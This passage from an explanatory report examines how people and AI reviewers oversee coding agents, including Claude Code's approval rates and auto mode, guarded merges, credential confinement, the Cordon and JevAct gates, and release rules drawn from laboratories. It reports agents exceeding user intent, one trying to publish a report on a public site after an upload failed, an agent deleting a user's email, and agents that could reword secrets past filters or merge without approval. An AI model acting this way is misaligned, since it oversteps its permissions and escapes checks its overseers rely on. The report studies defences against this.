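| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it can't show how the radiologists would have done without any. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), found that they were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. Correct advice helped them a great deal, so whether the advice is useful overall depends on how often it's wrong.

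In these studies, people judge a finding or a short message. A coding agent may instead produce hundreds of lines of code, and the important mistakes may not be visible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent. Its output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes had a *silent defect*, meaning that it appeared to work but was wrong. The researchers recorded what participants did and where they looked, and asked how they felt about the result.

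Participants were often highly confident even when they had missed silent defects, so asking reviewers how sure they are wouldn't help much. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault, and some saw that evidence but misread it. In the earlier billing example, a generic check would be to run the program and see that it produces bills. To find out whether the repair worked, the reviewer has to try it on the kind of customer who was charged twice.

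A better display may not solve this either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants using a conventional display, which showed a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, missed small errors that had a large effect. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that measured only review time and user satisfaction would have judged the new interface a success.

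It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures, and that researchers have only begun to look at what users do in their own jobs. A developer who will have to maintain the code for years has better reasons to check it than a paid participant, and knows better where it's likely to break. But that developer may also have to review 30 other changes that day.

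*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they work. Live supervision would at least let someone step in before an irreversible action. But one common form, in which the agent stops to ask permission before each risky step, also has problems.

### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

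In manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them.

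That may well be true, but the approval rate can't establish it. The share of requests that users reject depends on three things:

rejection rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of requests that a user should reject, d is the share of those that the user does reject, and f is the share of acceptable requests that the user rejects. A rejection rate of 3 percent is compatible with almost any value of d. The invented figures below show two users who each receive 10,000 requests, of which 200 are dangerous.

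| User | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 200 of 200 | 100 of 9,800 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 6 of 200 | 294 of 9,800 | 97% |

If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them. Anthropic says most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

It also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that users of the same product can push back, perhaps because a plan comes at a natural pause and is worth reading. But a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they might reject one for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different approach. The gap between 3 and 39 percent therefore doesn't measure how much more carefully people read plans.

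To measure d directly, researchers have to plant a request that users should reject. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. They rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

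This is much stronger evidence of careless review than the approval rate, and the decline suggests that the number of requests is part of the cause. But the testers worked in a test environment with no code or data of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its own product.

Many real users avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62 percent have at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop requesting permission for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks turned off. Any estimate of how well people review requests leaves out actions taken without one.

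### Can AI do the reviewing?

Anthropic's alternative is *auto mode*, in which a second AI model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. It became the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a plausible one could lead it to approve something dangerous. A quick filter checks each action and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again at greater length. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

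Anthropic tested this reviewer on the same dangerous commands it had shown to the 1,053 testers, so what the reviewer caught can be compared with what the testers caught.

| | AI blocked it | AI allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The AI caught 89 percent of the commands. Requiring approval from both the AI and a person would have stopped only six more, raising the total to 89.6 percent. People caught 13.6 percent of all the commands but only 5 percent of those the AI missed, so both seem to have struggled with some of the same ones. A company that adds a tired human to an AI reviewer can't count on the two to make up for each other's mistakes.

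The AI reviewer does less well when the danger is less obvious. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Anthropic's agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the reviewer let through 17 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

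The reviewer raised few false alarms, blocking about 40 (0.4 percent) of 10,000 routine actions by Anthropic's staff. Blocking more would catch more dangerous actions. The quick filter alone missed only 6.6 percent of the 52 dangerous actions, but it would also have blocked about 850 of the routine ones. Users blocked that often might turn the checks off again.

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because an AI model graded the harm, users chose their own mode, and the figures cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode led the safety systems to flag more harmless sessions, its percentage would fall without any reduction in harm.

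The reviewer has stopped some escapes inside Anthropic. In one case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this and asked the user what to do. A similar check could plausibly have stopped the agent at Meta from posting its answer, if it required approval for posts on an internal forum.

Such a reviewer checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it, but not whether the work is good. It could approve the faulty billing repair, since the developer asked for that code to be edited, and it would have had no reason to question KPMG's claims about UBS.

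Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its testers performed so poorly. The testers were approving one small command after another, but a developer who has only one high-stakes change to review that day, and knows it could take down a live service, is in a much better position to read it properly.

Judging finished work may be harder for an AI, especially if the work is its own. The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the models it tested preferred their own output to better work by people. If that preference holds more widely, a company that asks a model to choose between the model's draft and an employee's could publish the worse one.

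## How can software block an agent's output until review is recorded?

A company that requires a second developer to approve every code change must also ensure that it releases the same code the developer approved. Many systems record the approval in one place, such as a web page or a log, and release the work from another. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log entry recording that Alice approved. The entry doesn't identify the version she saw, the steps that led to the release or the rules in force at the time, so the program that releases the work can't use it to decide whether to go ahead.

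This mattered less when people did the merging, because the person who approved a change usually also held the login session that authorised the merge. Now an agent may hold the credentials to merge while someone else is still reviewing the change, and it can merge without waiting for approval.

GitHub, a code-hosting service, has had to close gaps of this kind. According to its *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), GitHub used to pool approvals from separate pull requests (proposed changes) with the same code and destination, so people could merge code even though no single request had enough approvals. They could also create the merged version on their own computers, add unreviewed changes, and upload the result. On protected branches, GitHub now rejects a merge made this way unless its contents exactly match the merge GitHub generates.

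### A guarded merge, step by step

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that software check the approval at the moment of release. Their main example is a code merge, so the billing repair described earlier can illustrate the design.

When the merge process starts, a program outside the agent's control records the current version of the company's approval policy and the current state of the *ledger*, a log in which software can add entries but not change old ones. Another program checks the merge plan and rejects it if any route to the merge lacks the kind of approval the policy requires.

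The second developer then sees a fixed bundle of evidence, including the changed lines, the test output, the results of automated code analysis and the repository's policies. The system stores this bundle and the version of the software that displayed it, and calculates a *hash* of the code, a short string that would almost certainly change if even one character of the code did. The developer can approve, edit or reject the change, and the system adds the decision to the ledger with the developer's identity and credentials, the policy version, the time and the hashes.

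Only one component, the *commit adapter*, holds the credential for merging. It looks up the decision and merges the code only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What the adapter checks | A billing merge it would block |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on the path taken | The steps that actually ran include the approval required for that route | A change to deployment settings with only the approval for ordinary code |
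| Same policy and record state | The decision used the policy version and ledger state noted at the start | One with an approval from an earlier attempt, under an older policy |
| Same artifact | The code about to be merged has the hash in the decision | One with a line added after approval |
| Valid reuse or automation | Any reused decision or automatic rule meets its own requirements | One that reuses the approval of a developer who has since lost reviewing rights |

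Noting the policy at the start means that a merge can still go through under the old rules if the company tightens them while the developer is reading. But it also means that an investigator can later establish exactly which rules applied.

The design lets a system reuse an old approval if the evidence and policy match and the original reviewer's credentials are still sufficient. For each reuse, the system must write a new ledger entry that traces back to an original decision by a person or an approved rule. An automatic rule might let documentation changes through without review if every file is on an approved list and the automated checks pass. Changes to login code or deployment scripts would still need review by a person.

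### Keeping the credential away from the agent

The four conditions have no effect if the agent can merge the code by itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues call the remedy *credential confinement* and describe three ways to achieve it. The company can give only the adapter a short-lived token that works for one merge of one version of the code. It can block the agent's network access to the merge service, so that every request has to pass through the adapter. Or it can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can't read the credential.

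Common coding agents often lack this separation. Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that these agents typically run commands with access to the user's credentials. Yue's email agent had the same weakness.

GitHub already sells something close to credential confinement for deploying code to live servers. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that a company can store its server passwords in a protected environment, where an automated job can't read them until a named reviewer approves the job. The company can also stop the person who started a deployment from approving it. However, only one of the listed reviewers has to approve, and administrators can bypass these rules unless the company changes the default setting.

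*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line in network operations, separating the authority to propose a change from the authority to carry it out. An agent may draft a new network configuration but cannot apply it. The survey finds fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change or run things. This is a good reason to let agents propose changes well before letting them execute any.

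### When the code changes after approval

Suppose the second developer approves the billing fix at 10:00, and at 10:05 the agent adds a line to satisfy a formatting check. The code's hash no longer matches the one in the approval, so the adapter blocks the merge and the system can ask for a fresh review. The extra line is probably harmless, but the hash changes whether a new line is harmless or dangerous. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, a guide for open-source projects, warns that an attacker could wait for approval and add dangerous code just before the merge.

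If the reviewer corrects the code before approving it, the system records the hashes of the original code, the edit and the result, and the adapter will merge only the result.

GitHub's branch protection includes a similar check. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the service records the set of changes that the reviewer approved. If the company turns on an optional setting, GitHub cancels the approval when the changes no longer match that record, or when the shared code they are based on brings in something new after the review. The second condition matters because a billing fix that was correct for Monday's version of the program could be wrong for Tuesday's, even if nobody has touched the fix.

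Busy projects may find it tiresome to collect every approval again after each small edit. GitHub lets them keep earlier approvals as long as someone other than the last person to change the code approves the latest version. It recommends the stricter setting, which requires every approval again, for companies worried about people adding unapproved content to approved requests.

### Replaying 271,035 decisions

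Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design on public records of decisions people had already made. The records covered code changes written by agents, machine translations that Wikipedia editors corrected before publication, and writing suggestions that people accepted, edited or rejected. The team calculated how many reviews the system could have skipped, and how often its decision would have differed from the person's.

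| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions replayed | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews skipped by reusing decisions | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| – disagreements, as a share of all decisions | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reviews skipped with automatic rules added | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% (no rule) |
| – disagreements, as a share of all decisions | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |
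| – disagreements, as a share of skipped reviews | About 1% | About 42% | About 38% |

The last row is the most useful for deciding whether to skip reviews, because the system's decision can differ from a person's only in cases it decides alone. By that measure, the rule for documentation did well and the other two workloads did badly.

The matching rules probably explain part of the difference. For code, the old and new cases had to have the same changes and the same test results, so matches were rare. For translations, the system compared the original text and the language pair. For writing suggestions, it compared the preceding text and the prompt template. In neither case did it compare the AI's output, so a reused approval could cover words that nobody had read.

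The rule for translations skipped review if a segment was short, came from a low-risk source and passed checks on its vocabulary and structure. It raised the share of skipped reviews by 8.21 percentage points and the disagreements by 5.20 points. Editors had therefore changed about 63 percent of the segments that the rule would have published untouched (5.20 divided by 8.21), or about 12,300 of roughly 19,400.

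Many of those edits may have been matters of taste. The team searched for patterns in all 25,004 disagreements among skipped translations and could classify only 3,444. Editors had smoothed clumsy phrasing in 1,768 of these, moved phrases around in 1,531, and replaced a specialist term in 145. The rule's checks could not detect any of these problems. The ledger did make it easy to trace the added disagreement to the rule, because each entry shows whether a person, a reused decision or a rule let the text through.

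The replay tested the software's record-keeping more than its ability to block output. The software reproduced the right hash for all 252,386 records that included the finished work. In a separate test, it correctly sorted 999 invented merge plans into those with the required approvals and those without. But Bindschaedler and colleagues haven't compared the design with a working system such as GitHub's, or tested whether an agent could get around the adapter. The public records also contained no proof of reviewers' credentials, so the reuse figures measure how often similar cases recurred, not how many approvals a real system could safely reuse.

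The team also did not test whether the reviewers were right. It measured disagreement with their decisions, so a careless approval counts as much as a careful one. All four conditions can still hold if the second developer approves the billing fix without reading it, as Anthropic's testers did with most of the dangerous commands planted for them to review.

### Holding back a whole task's effects

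A gate on a single action can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a system failure. It reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. A filter that searches outgoing text for the exact key could miss it if the agent has reworded or encoded it.

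Cordon, the system that Chen and colleagues built, waits until it can check these steps together. It sits between the agent and its tools. It makes changes it can undo, such as editing or deleting a file, in a *shadow* copy that the agent can use but nobody else sees. It holds actions it can't undo, such as sending a message or calling an outside service, in an *outbox*. It also records where each piece of information came from, so it can trace the message back through the summary to the log with the key.

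Cordon then checks the whole chain against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy. If the chain passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the messages. If not, it discards the changes and cancels the messages. External actions such as sending messages have to wait until the checks are complete, because software can restore a deleted file from a copy but can't undo a message that colleagues have read.

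The team tried this on 45 risky tasks, made by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. Without protection, the agent took the forbidden action in all 45. The existing defences stopped 14 in time, noticed five too late and missed 26. Cordon intercepted all 45. The comparison exaggerates Cordon's advantage, because the team tested each existing defence alone, on five tasks, while a company might use several together. The team also designed the tasks around risks that depend on several steps, which is what Cordon checks for.

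Staging also takes time. In the table, "approve", "reject" and "mixed" are different ways of answering Cordon's requests for approval.

| Mode | Mean time per task | Text processed by the model, in tokens | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No staging | 25.55 s | 1.89 million | 0 |
| Cordon, approve | 31.35 s | 1.36 million | 45 |
| Cordon, reject | 23.64 s | 1.42 million | 36 |
| Cordon, mixed | 31.12 s | 1.45 million | 40 |

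Chen and colleagues report in their introduction that Cordon reduced the time per task by 24.6 to 27.9 percent, but that excludes the time spent waiting for approval. With the wait included, approving everything made tasks 22.7 percent slower. Comparing the two figures suggests an approval took about 12 seconds. Reading a long change would take a reviewer far longer. The savings come largely from stopping risky work early, so a company whose tasks are mostly harmless shouldn't expect them.

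Cordon didn't noticeably reduce the agent's ability to do ordinary work. On one set of harmless tasks, the success rate was 90 percent with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it, and on another it was 100 percent both ways. In 15 trials of undoing failed work, Cordon reversed the agent's changes in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume the task every time. The most thorough standard command in Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, let the agent resume in 12 of 15.

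### Failing open and failing closed

Every gate needs a rule for when the check breaks down or never reaches a clear answer. A gate *fails closed* if it keeps holding the output, as a bank vault should stay locked when the power goes out. It *fails open* if it lets the output through, as a fire exit should unlock in the same power cut.

Guarded Commits fails closed, because the adapter won't merge anything without a valid decision in the ledger. Cordon mostly does too. After a crash, messages waiting in its outbox stay there, and it resends a message that may already have gone out only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Its weak point is a tool whose effects it can't observe. Cordon either blocks such a tool or fails open, letting it run and recording that the action went beyond Cordon's control.

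*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a decision gate that checks an agent's actions against a company's policy just before they take effect. The gate deliberately fails open. Ordinary code checks facts such as dates and amounts, and a small AI model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed.

Suppose an airline customer wants to cancel a booking made 13 days ago, and the policy doesn't allow it. The agent tries to cancel anyway. JevAct discards the attempt and sends back the rule that the agent broke. If the agent tries again, JevAct discards that attempt too, this time with an instruction to reply to the customer instead. If the agent tries a third time, JevAct has reached its limit of two revisions, and the cancellation goes through unchecked.

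JevAct also fails open in two smaller ways. If its checking code crashes, it treats the crash as a finding of no violation. And it counts the model's answer against an action only if the model's confidence that the action fails a requirement is at least 95 percent.

The gate still improved results in many of the tests. The table compares how often agents completed a simulated task in all three attempts, with and without JevAct.

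| Type of task | Agents that improved | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone and internet support | 8 of 8 | +6.1 to +41.2 |
| Using software tools, with no written policy | 9 of 9 | +0.1 to +9.6 |
| Airline bookings | 4 of 6 | −4.0 to +10.0 |

It is unclear how much of this comes from the checks. For one agent on the airline tasks, the real checks helped, while sending every action back once, unchecked, achieved little. For another, sending actions back unchecked helped as much as JevAct did. The gain on the support tasks also disappeared when the researchers used a different AI model to play the customer.

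The small model cost less than a fifth of a US cent per airline task, while larger commercial models cost one to two cents for the same job. On the support tasks, revisions also increased the amount of text the agents had to process, by 28 percent for GPT-4.1, for example.

The judge model missed most mistakes. In a test on 260 airline actions that researchers had already marked right or wrong, the model used its questions to catch 32 of the 101 wrong ones and wrongly flagged two of the 159 right ones. For 42 of the wrong actions, no question covered the mistake, because the questions were about the airline's policy, not the customer's request. These figures leave out the checking code.

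Failing open can make sense when a check is often wrong. JevAct also intervenes when a support agent is about to give up and transfer the customer to a person. In a replay of 609 such moments, it flagged 193 of the 245 possible repairs that the customer didn't need. If it had blocked every transfer until the agent had tried all the flagged repairs, many customers would have been stuck with a machine suggesting pointless repairs.

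That argument doesn't extend to cancelling a booking, which may be hard to reverse. When the revisions run out, the gate could pass the decision to a person, as Claude Code's auto mode does after three blocks in a row. But failing closed stops work whenever the reviewer is away, and people under pressure may look for a way around the gate. Laboratories accept a similar delay when autoverification holds a result for a specialist. For an agent, it makes sense to fail closed where a mistake would be hard to undo and to fail open where the main risk is a wasted minute.

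### What current coding tools enforce

Most coding agents check commands just before running them. OpenAI's Codex agent can be set to ask the user before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave its sandbox, or never. Users can also send these approval requests to a second AI agent. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users write rules that always block certain actions or always require the user's approval, and it applies those rules before auto mode's reviewing model evaluates an action. These controls can prevent a dangerous command, but Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the controls leave no approval record that a later merge could depend on.

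Branch protection comes closer to the Guarded Commits design. A company can require a set number of approvals, cancel them when the code changes and require automated tests to pass. GitHub ties an approval to the changed lines, but not to a stored copy of all the evidence, the policy version or the path the work took. Bindschaedler and colleagues surveyed existing systems and found none that met all four of their conditions without extra configuration.

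GitHub's default settings leave gaps that a company can close without new software. Administrators are exempt from the rules unless the company applies the rules to them too. GitHub also accepts a required test with the status "skipped", so a test that never ran can satisfy the rule.

When a developer gives a task to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, that developer's approval of the result doesn't count towards the required number of approvals, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. This prevents one person from using an agent to write a change and then approving it alone. By default, a person must also click a button before Copilot's code can trigger automated jobs, which may have access to passwords. Waiting for the click slows down testing, so administrators have been able to turn that step off since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding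 agent Actions workflows* (2026).

A recorded approval no longer has to come from a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that Copilot's approval can count towards the required number. The feature is off by default, companies can limit it to certain files, and new code cancels Copilot's approval as it cancels a person's. If the billing company turned it on for its payment code and required only one approval, the gate would work as before, but no second developer would have to read the fix.

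The clearest staging gate in everyday use may be the one at npm, a registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages. Publishing there can quickly affect many people because other programs install the packages automatically. npm's *Staged publishing* describes a system in which a developer or automated process uploads a package to a queue. Nobody can install the package until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password.

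Companies can also stop an automated process from skipping the queue. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a setting that makes npm reject any attempt by that process to publish directly. An agent using the process could prepare a release but not make it public. Some older access tokens still allow direct publishing without a second proof of identity. GitHub expects to remove that option around January 2027, according to its *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

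Approval through the queue proves that a maintainer was present, but not that they looked at the package. npm is introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer release up to 100 packages with one confirmation and one identity check. Maintainers can download and inspect each package first, but npm doesn't require them to open any.

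## Which release rules should AI agents take from laboratories?

Early release is worthwhile when the good done by right answers outweighs the harm done by wrong ones. Suppose an output is wrong with probability p. Compared with waiting, using it now brings a benefit b if it is right and causes a harm h if it is wrong. Release pays when

(1 − p) × b > p × h

or, rearranged, when h ÷ b is less than (1 − p) ÷ p. The right-hand side is the number of right answers for each wrong one. In the comparison by Schifman and colleagues, 4,962 Gram stains agreed with the final culture and 59 did not. A wrong result could therefore do up to 84 times as much harm as a right one does good before early release stopped paying.

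| Gram stain results | Right | Wrong | Highest harm at which release pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,962 | 59 | 84 × benefit |
| Gram-positive bacilli | 315 | 20 | 16 × benefit |
| Mixed cultures | 84 | 22 | 3.8 × benefit |
| Everything else | 4,563 | 17 | 268 × benefit |

The benefit and the harm include only what the result changes. At the US centre where most truly infected patients were already on vancomycin when the laboratory called, the call did little for them, so b was much smaller than the value of treating sepsis. The low limit for mixed cultures is also hard to use, because staff often learn that a culture is mixed only after they have reported the stain.

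### What the calculation leaves out

The formula doesn't account for corrections. If a correction would prevent a share r of the harm, h becomes h × (1 − r). Suppose an output's errors do 100 times as much harm as its right answers do good. At the Gram stain's overall error rate, releasing it early would be a mistake. But if corrections reach people in time to prevent half the harm, the ratio falls to 50 and early release becomes worthwhile. The share r may be high for a faulty billing change, because the company can refund customers, but it is zero if an agent deletes the only copy of their records.

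The formula also treats each output separately. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, each with a 1 percent chance of error. If the errors are unrelated, about 100 outputs will be wrong, and staff who notice the early ones can look for the cause. But the 1 percent might be the chance of a single shared fault that makes all 10,000 wrong. The expected number of errors is still 100, but a company that can refund 100 overcharged customers may not survive overcharging 10,000.

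Laboratory rules address parts of both problems. The proposals below adapt six of these rules to AI agents. The proposals are untested inferences from laboratory practice and the AI failures described earlier.

### A status that software must read

An agent's output should carry a status, and any software that publishes, merges or executes the output should have to read that status first. The status should record who has checked the output, what is missing and whether later work may contradict it, so one word such as "draft" is not enough. Software should treat a blank field as "unchecked", and the agent should not be able to fill in the reviewer's name.

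At Meta, this rule could have kept the agent's answer off the forum, or at least labeled it as unchecked. KPMG's publishing software could have blocked a report with no named reviewer, though an employee could have entered a name without opening any of the sources. The rule would not have helped Summer Yue, because her agent deleted her email directly and passed no document to anyone.

People will also copy text out of the system that records its status, just as they read laboratory results over the phone. The rule is therefore most useful between programs, where the receiving software can reject anything that arrives without a status.

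### No irreversible action on a provisional output

An agent should not take an irreversible action until its output has passed the required check. The nearest laboratory precedent is the US rule that generally bars employers from removing a transport worker from duty before a doctor has verified the drug test. Utah's Office of AI Policy applies a similar principle when it decides which medical uses of AI to test. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm and where the harm would be harder to undo.

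When the company sets up the agent's tools, it has to decide which actions are irreversible, because an agent that misjudges a task may also misjudge which actions can be undone. The company can often make an action reversible instead of banning it. If Yue's agent had been able only to move messages to a holding folder, she could have restored them after it lost her instruction.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, which is why doctors treat suspected sepsis before any result arrives. An agent that responds to computer failures may face the same choice. Bilal and colleagues describe a service that slows down after a routine update. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few queries to find the cause and proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature. The change must pass policy checks, then goes first to a small part of the system and is reversed if certain conditions are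 met. This allows a fast response without exposing the whole service to a change based on an unchecked diagnosis. If no reversible remedy exists and delay is dangerous, somebody with authority over the service should decide, as a doctor does for a patient with suspected sepsis.

### A right to defer

Pathologists can tell a surgeon that they don't know yet. AI models can also decline to answer, but they differ greatly in how often they do. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by a firm that compares AI models, measures this with what it calls the hallucination rate:

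hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have a rate of 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8 percent, so a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much.

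A model can guess often and still score well. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79 percent correct and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the firm's description, the model answered about 12 percent of the questions wrong. It would then have given wrong answers to about 57 percent of the questions it didn't get right (12 of every 21).

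This scoring matches the early-release formula with h equal to b, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, the model should answer only when it was at least 91 percent sure. That ratio could also change which model is the better choice. The next table compares Fable's approximate results with those of an invented model that knows less but rarely guesses.

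| | Right | Wrong | Score if h = b | Score if h = 10b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | −41 |
| Invented cautious model | 60% | 2% | 58 | 40 |

In the review of 3,675 frozen sections, pathologists made 96 wrong diagnoses and deferred 114, so their score on this measure is 96 ÷ 210, or 46 percent, not far below GPT-6.2 Astra's. But wrong diagnoses were rare overall, and many came from sampling errors, which may have given the pathologist no reason to defer. Artificial Analysis removed questions that were easy for most models, so its figures don't predict error rates in everyday work.

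The more useful difference between laboratories and AI agents is what happens after a deferral. The surgeon knows that the pathologist may defer a diagnosis until better slides are ready. A user may think an agent that stops with "I'm not sure" has simply failed its task, and a developer who rewards completed tasks will train it to guess. A company should therefore record deferral as a valid outcome and send each deferred case to a named person.

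Utah requires something similar in its medical pilots. Companies must treat escalating a case to a person as the system working correctly, and the Utah Office of AI Policy says it writes the agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. There is still pressure to escalate less. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a system for renewing existing prescriptions declined to recommend renewal in 28 percent of cases, and that physicians judged 31 percent of those escalations too cautious. Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would remove overly cautious escalations in at most about 9 percent of all cases (0.28 × 0.31), and the company would need to check that the looser setting didn't also approve renewals the system had been right to decline.

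### Holds by risk class

A company can't afford to have people read everything, so it needs to decide which outputs to hold. A review pays for itself when

p × d × h > c

where d is the share of errors that the reviewer catches and c is the cost of the review, including the delay. Suppose a billing change has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, an error would cost $20,000 and a review costs $100. A reviewer who catches half of the errors saves an average of $500 per change, so the review is worth having. One who catches 5 percent saves $50, and the company is paying for a signature.

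Agents' actions are often easier to sort into risk classes than blood cultures. Before a merge, software can check whether the change touches the login code, and before a payment it can check the amount and the recipient. Bilal and colleagues propose a ladder of autonomy in which each rung specifies which tools the agent may use to read, which it may use to make changes, and which checks it can't bypass. Moving an agent up a rung then means adding checks along with new permissions.

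Nolla Health, whose AI system prescribes acne treatments in Utah, has to use classes of this kind. The system may choose only low-risk creams and gels, and the rules exclude patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. These hard stops apply before anyone judges whether the proposed treatment is good. However, they depend on accurate information, so a patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant will pass them.

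Evidence for relaxing a hold on one class of outputs should come from that class. Doctronic's pilot originally allowed the whole system to move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, so a group of medications with only ten prescriptions could have advanced with the rest. Under the revised agreement, each group needs its own 250, and the state must still approve the move. Ten prescriptions without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26 percent, while 250 lower that limit to 1.2 percent.

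Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that agreement with past human decisions is not enough to justify releasing a class of outputs automatically, and that the policy must also state which cases the rule covers, what its checks verify, which failures they would miss and how to reverse a mistake. Their replay supports this, since the rule for short, low-risk translations passed thousands of segments that editors had changed. A company still needs the agreement figures, though, because a list of failures that the checks would miss doesn't show how common those failures are.

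### A record of who used each output

When a laboratory corrects a report, it may not know that the patient has a new doctor. An agent's software could do better by logging every person and program that opens an output and linking each new document to its sources. If somebody later finds an error, the company can search for everything that depends on the faulty version, notify the users and ask them to confirm that they have acted on the correction, not just received it.

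KPMG could have used such a record to find the presentations and client documents that repeated its report, but not to reach the readers of a Czech newspaper. The record is therefore most useful inside an organisation, and a company should check an output more strictly before publishing it, because the company will then lose track of who uses it. A log of who read what is also sensitive, so the company should limit who can search it.

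The record should keep the original as well as the correction. Fortune (2026) compared Internet Archive copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's published hallucination rate was 4.2 percent in the early afternoon and 2 percent by 5:20 pm. The figure for its predecessor fell from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of performance. That may be a good reason, but anyone who had copied the 4.2 percent figure had to find the change for themselves. A laboratory would have had to issue a report marked as corrected and keep both numbers.

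### Audits of released work in Utah's prescribing pilot

Once a company releases outputs without approving each one, it has to check some of them afterwards. Nolla's one-year pilot, which runs until October 2027, moves from approving every output to checking samples after release. Trade press and the state describe the stages differently.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) | Utah Office of AI Policy |
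|---|---|---|
| Approval first | A physician approves every prescription for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| Review afterwards | The system prescribes alone for 500 patients, with daily physician review | Weekly physician review, after at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
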